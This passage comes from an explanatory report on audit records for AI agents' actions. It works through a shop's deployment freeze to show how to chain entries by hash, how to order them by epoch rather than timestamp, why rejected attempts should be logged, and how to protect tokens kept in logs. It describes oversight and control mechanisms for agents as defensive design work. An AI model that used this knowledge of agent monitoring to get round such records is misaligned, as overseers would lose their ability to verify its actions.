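| Deployment service | The command as received, its digest, the time on the service's clock, the epoch and task state it found, the nonce and the result |

These entries need to be linked to one another. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, uses a hash of each executed action to tie it to one earlier decision, and preserves the facts at the time of that decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds identifiers for the parent agent's record and the tool's record, which let a reviewer follow a release from the orchestrator to the service. The shop also needs a record of the final check, because the facts preserved at 23:52 may have changed by 23:58.

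Timestamps alone can put events in the wrong order. If the freeze control's clock were two minutes slow, its log would date the 22:41 freeze to 22:39. A job that the service properly released at 22:40 would then appear to have broken the freeze. The epoch avoids this problem because an entry marked epoch 7 must come before the change to epoch 8, whatever the clocks read. The deployment service should also number its entries so a reviewer can order events within one epoch and notice a missing entry.

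The log should also record refusals. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) recommends recording attempts that were rejected or referred to a person, and treats missing evidence as a failure of authorization. In the shop's log, the refusal at 22:42 is the best evidence that the freeze reached the deployment service.

*Brain API* (2026) reports a small test of what fuller records add. Its records contained the answers to all six of an auditor's questions about each of ten decisions, while an ordinary log of requests and verdicts contained the answers to two. The test favours the design, since two of the questions concerned alternatives that an ordinary checker never receives. It does show that a reviewer could verify all ten decisions from the records without access to the policies or the original inputs.

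A full set of records can show that someone used the engineer's account to approve the package at 21:50, but not whether the engineer read the details. Surapani and colleagues also warn that complete logs can contain personal data and access tokens, which makes them attractive to attackers. The shop can leave out the tokens and encrypt sensitive details, while keeping the digests, times and epochs readable for routine reviews.
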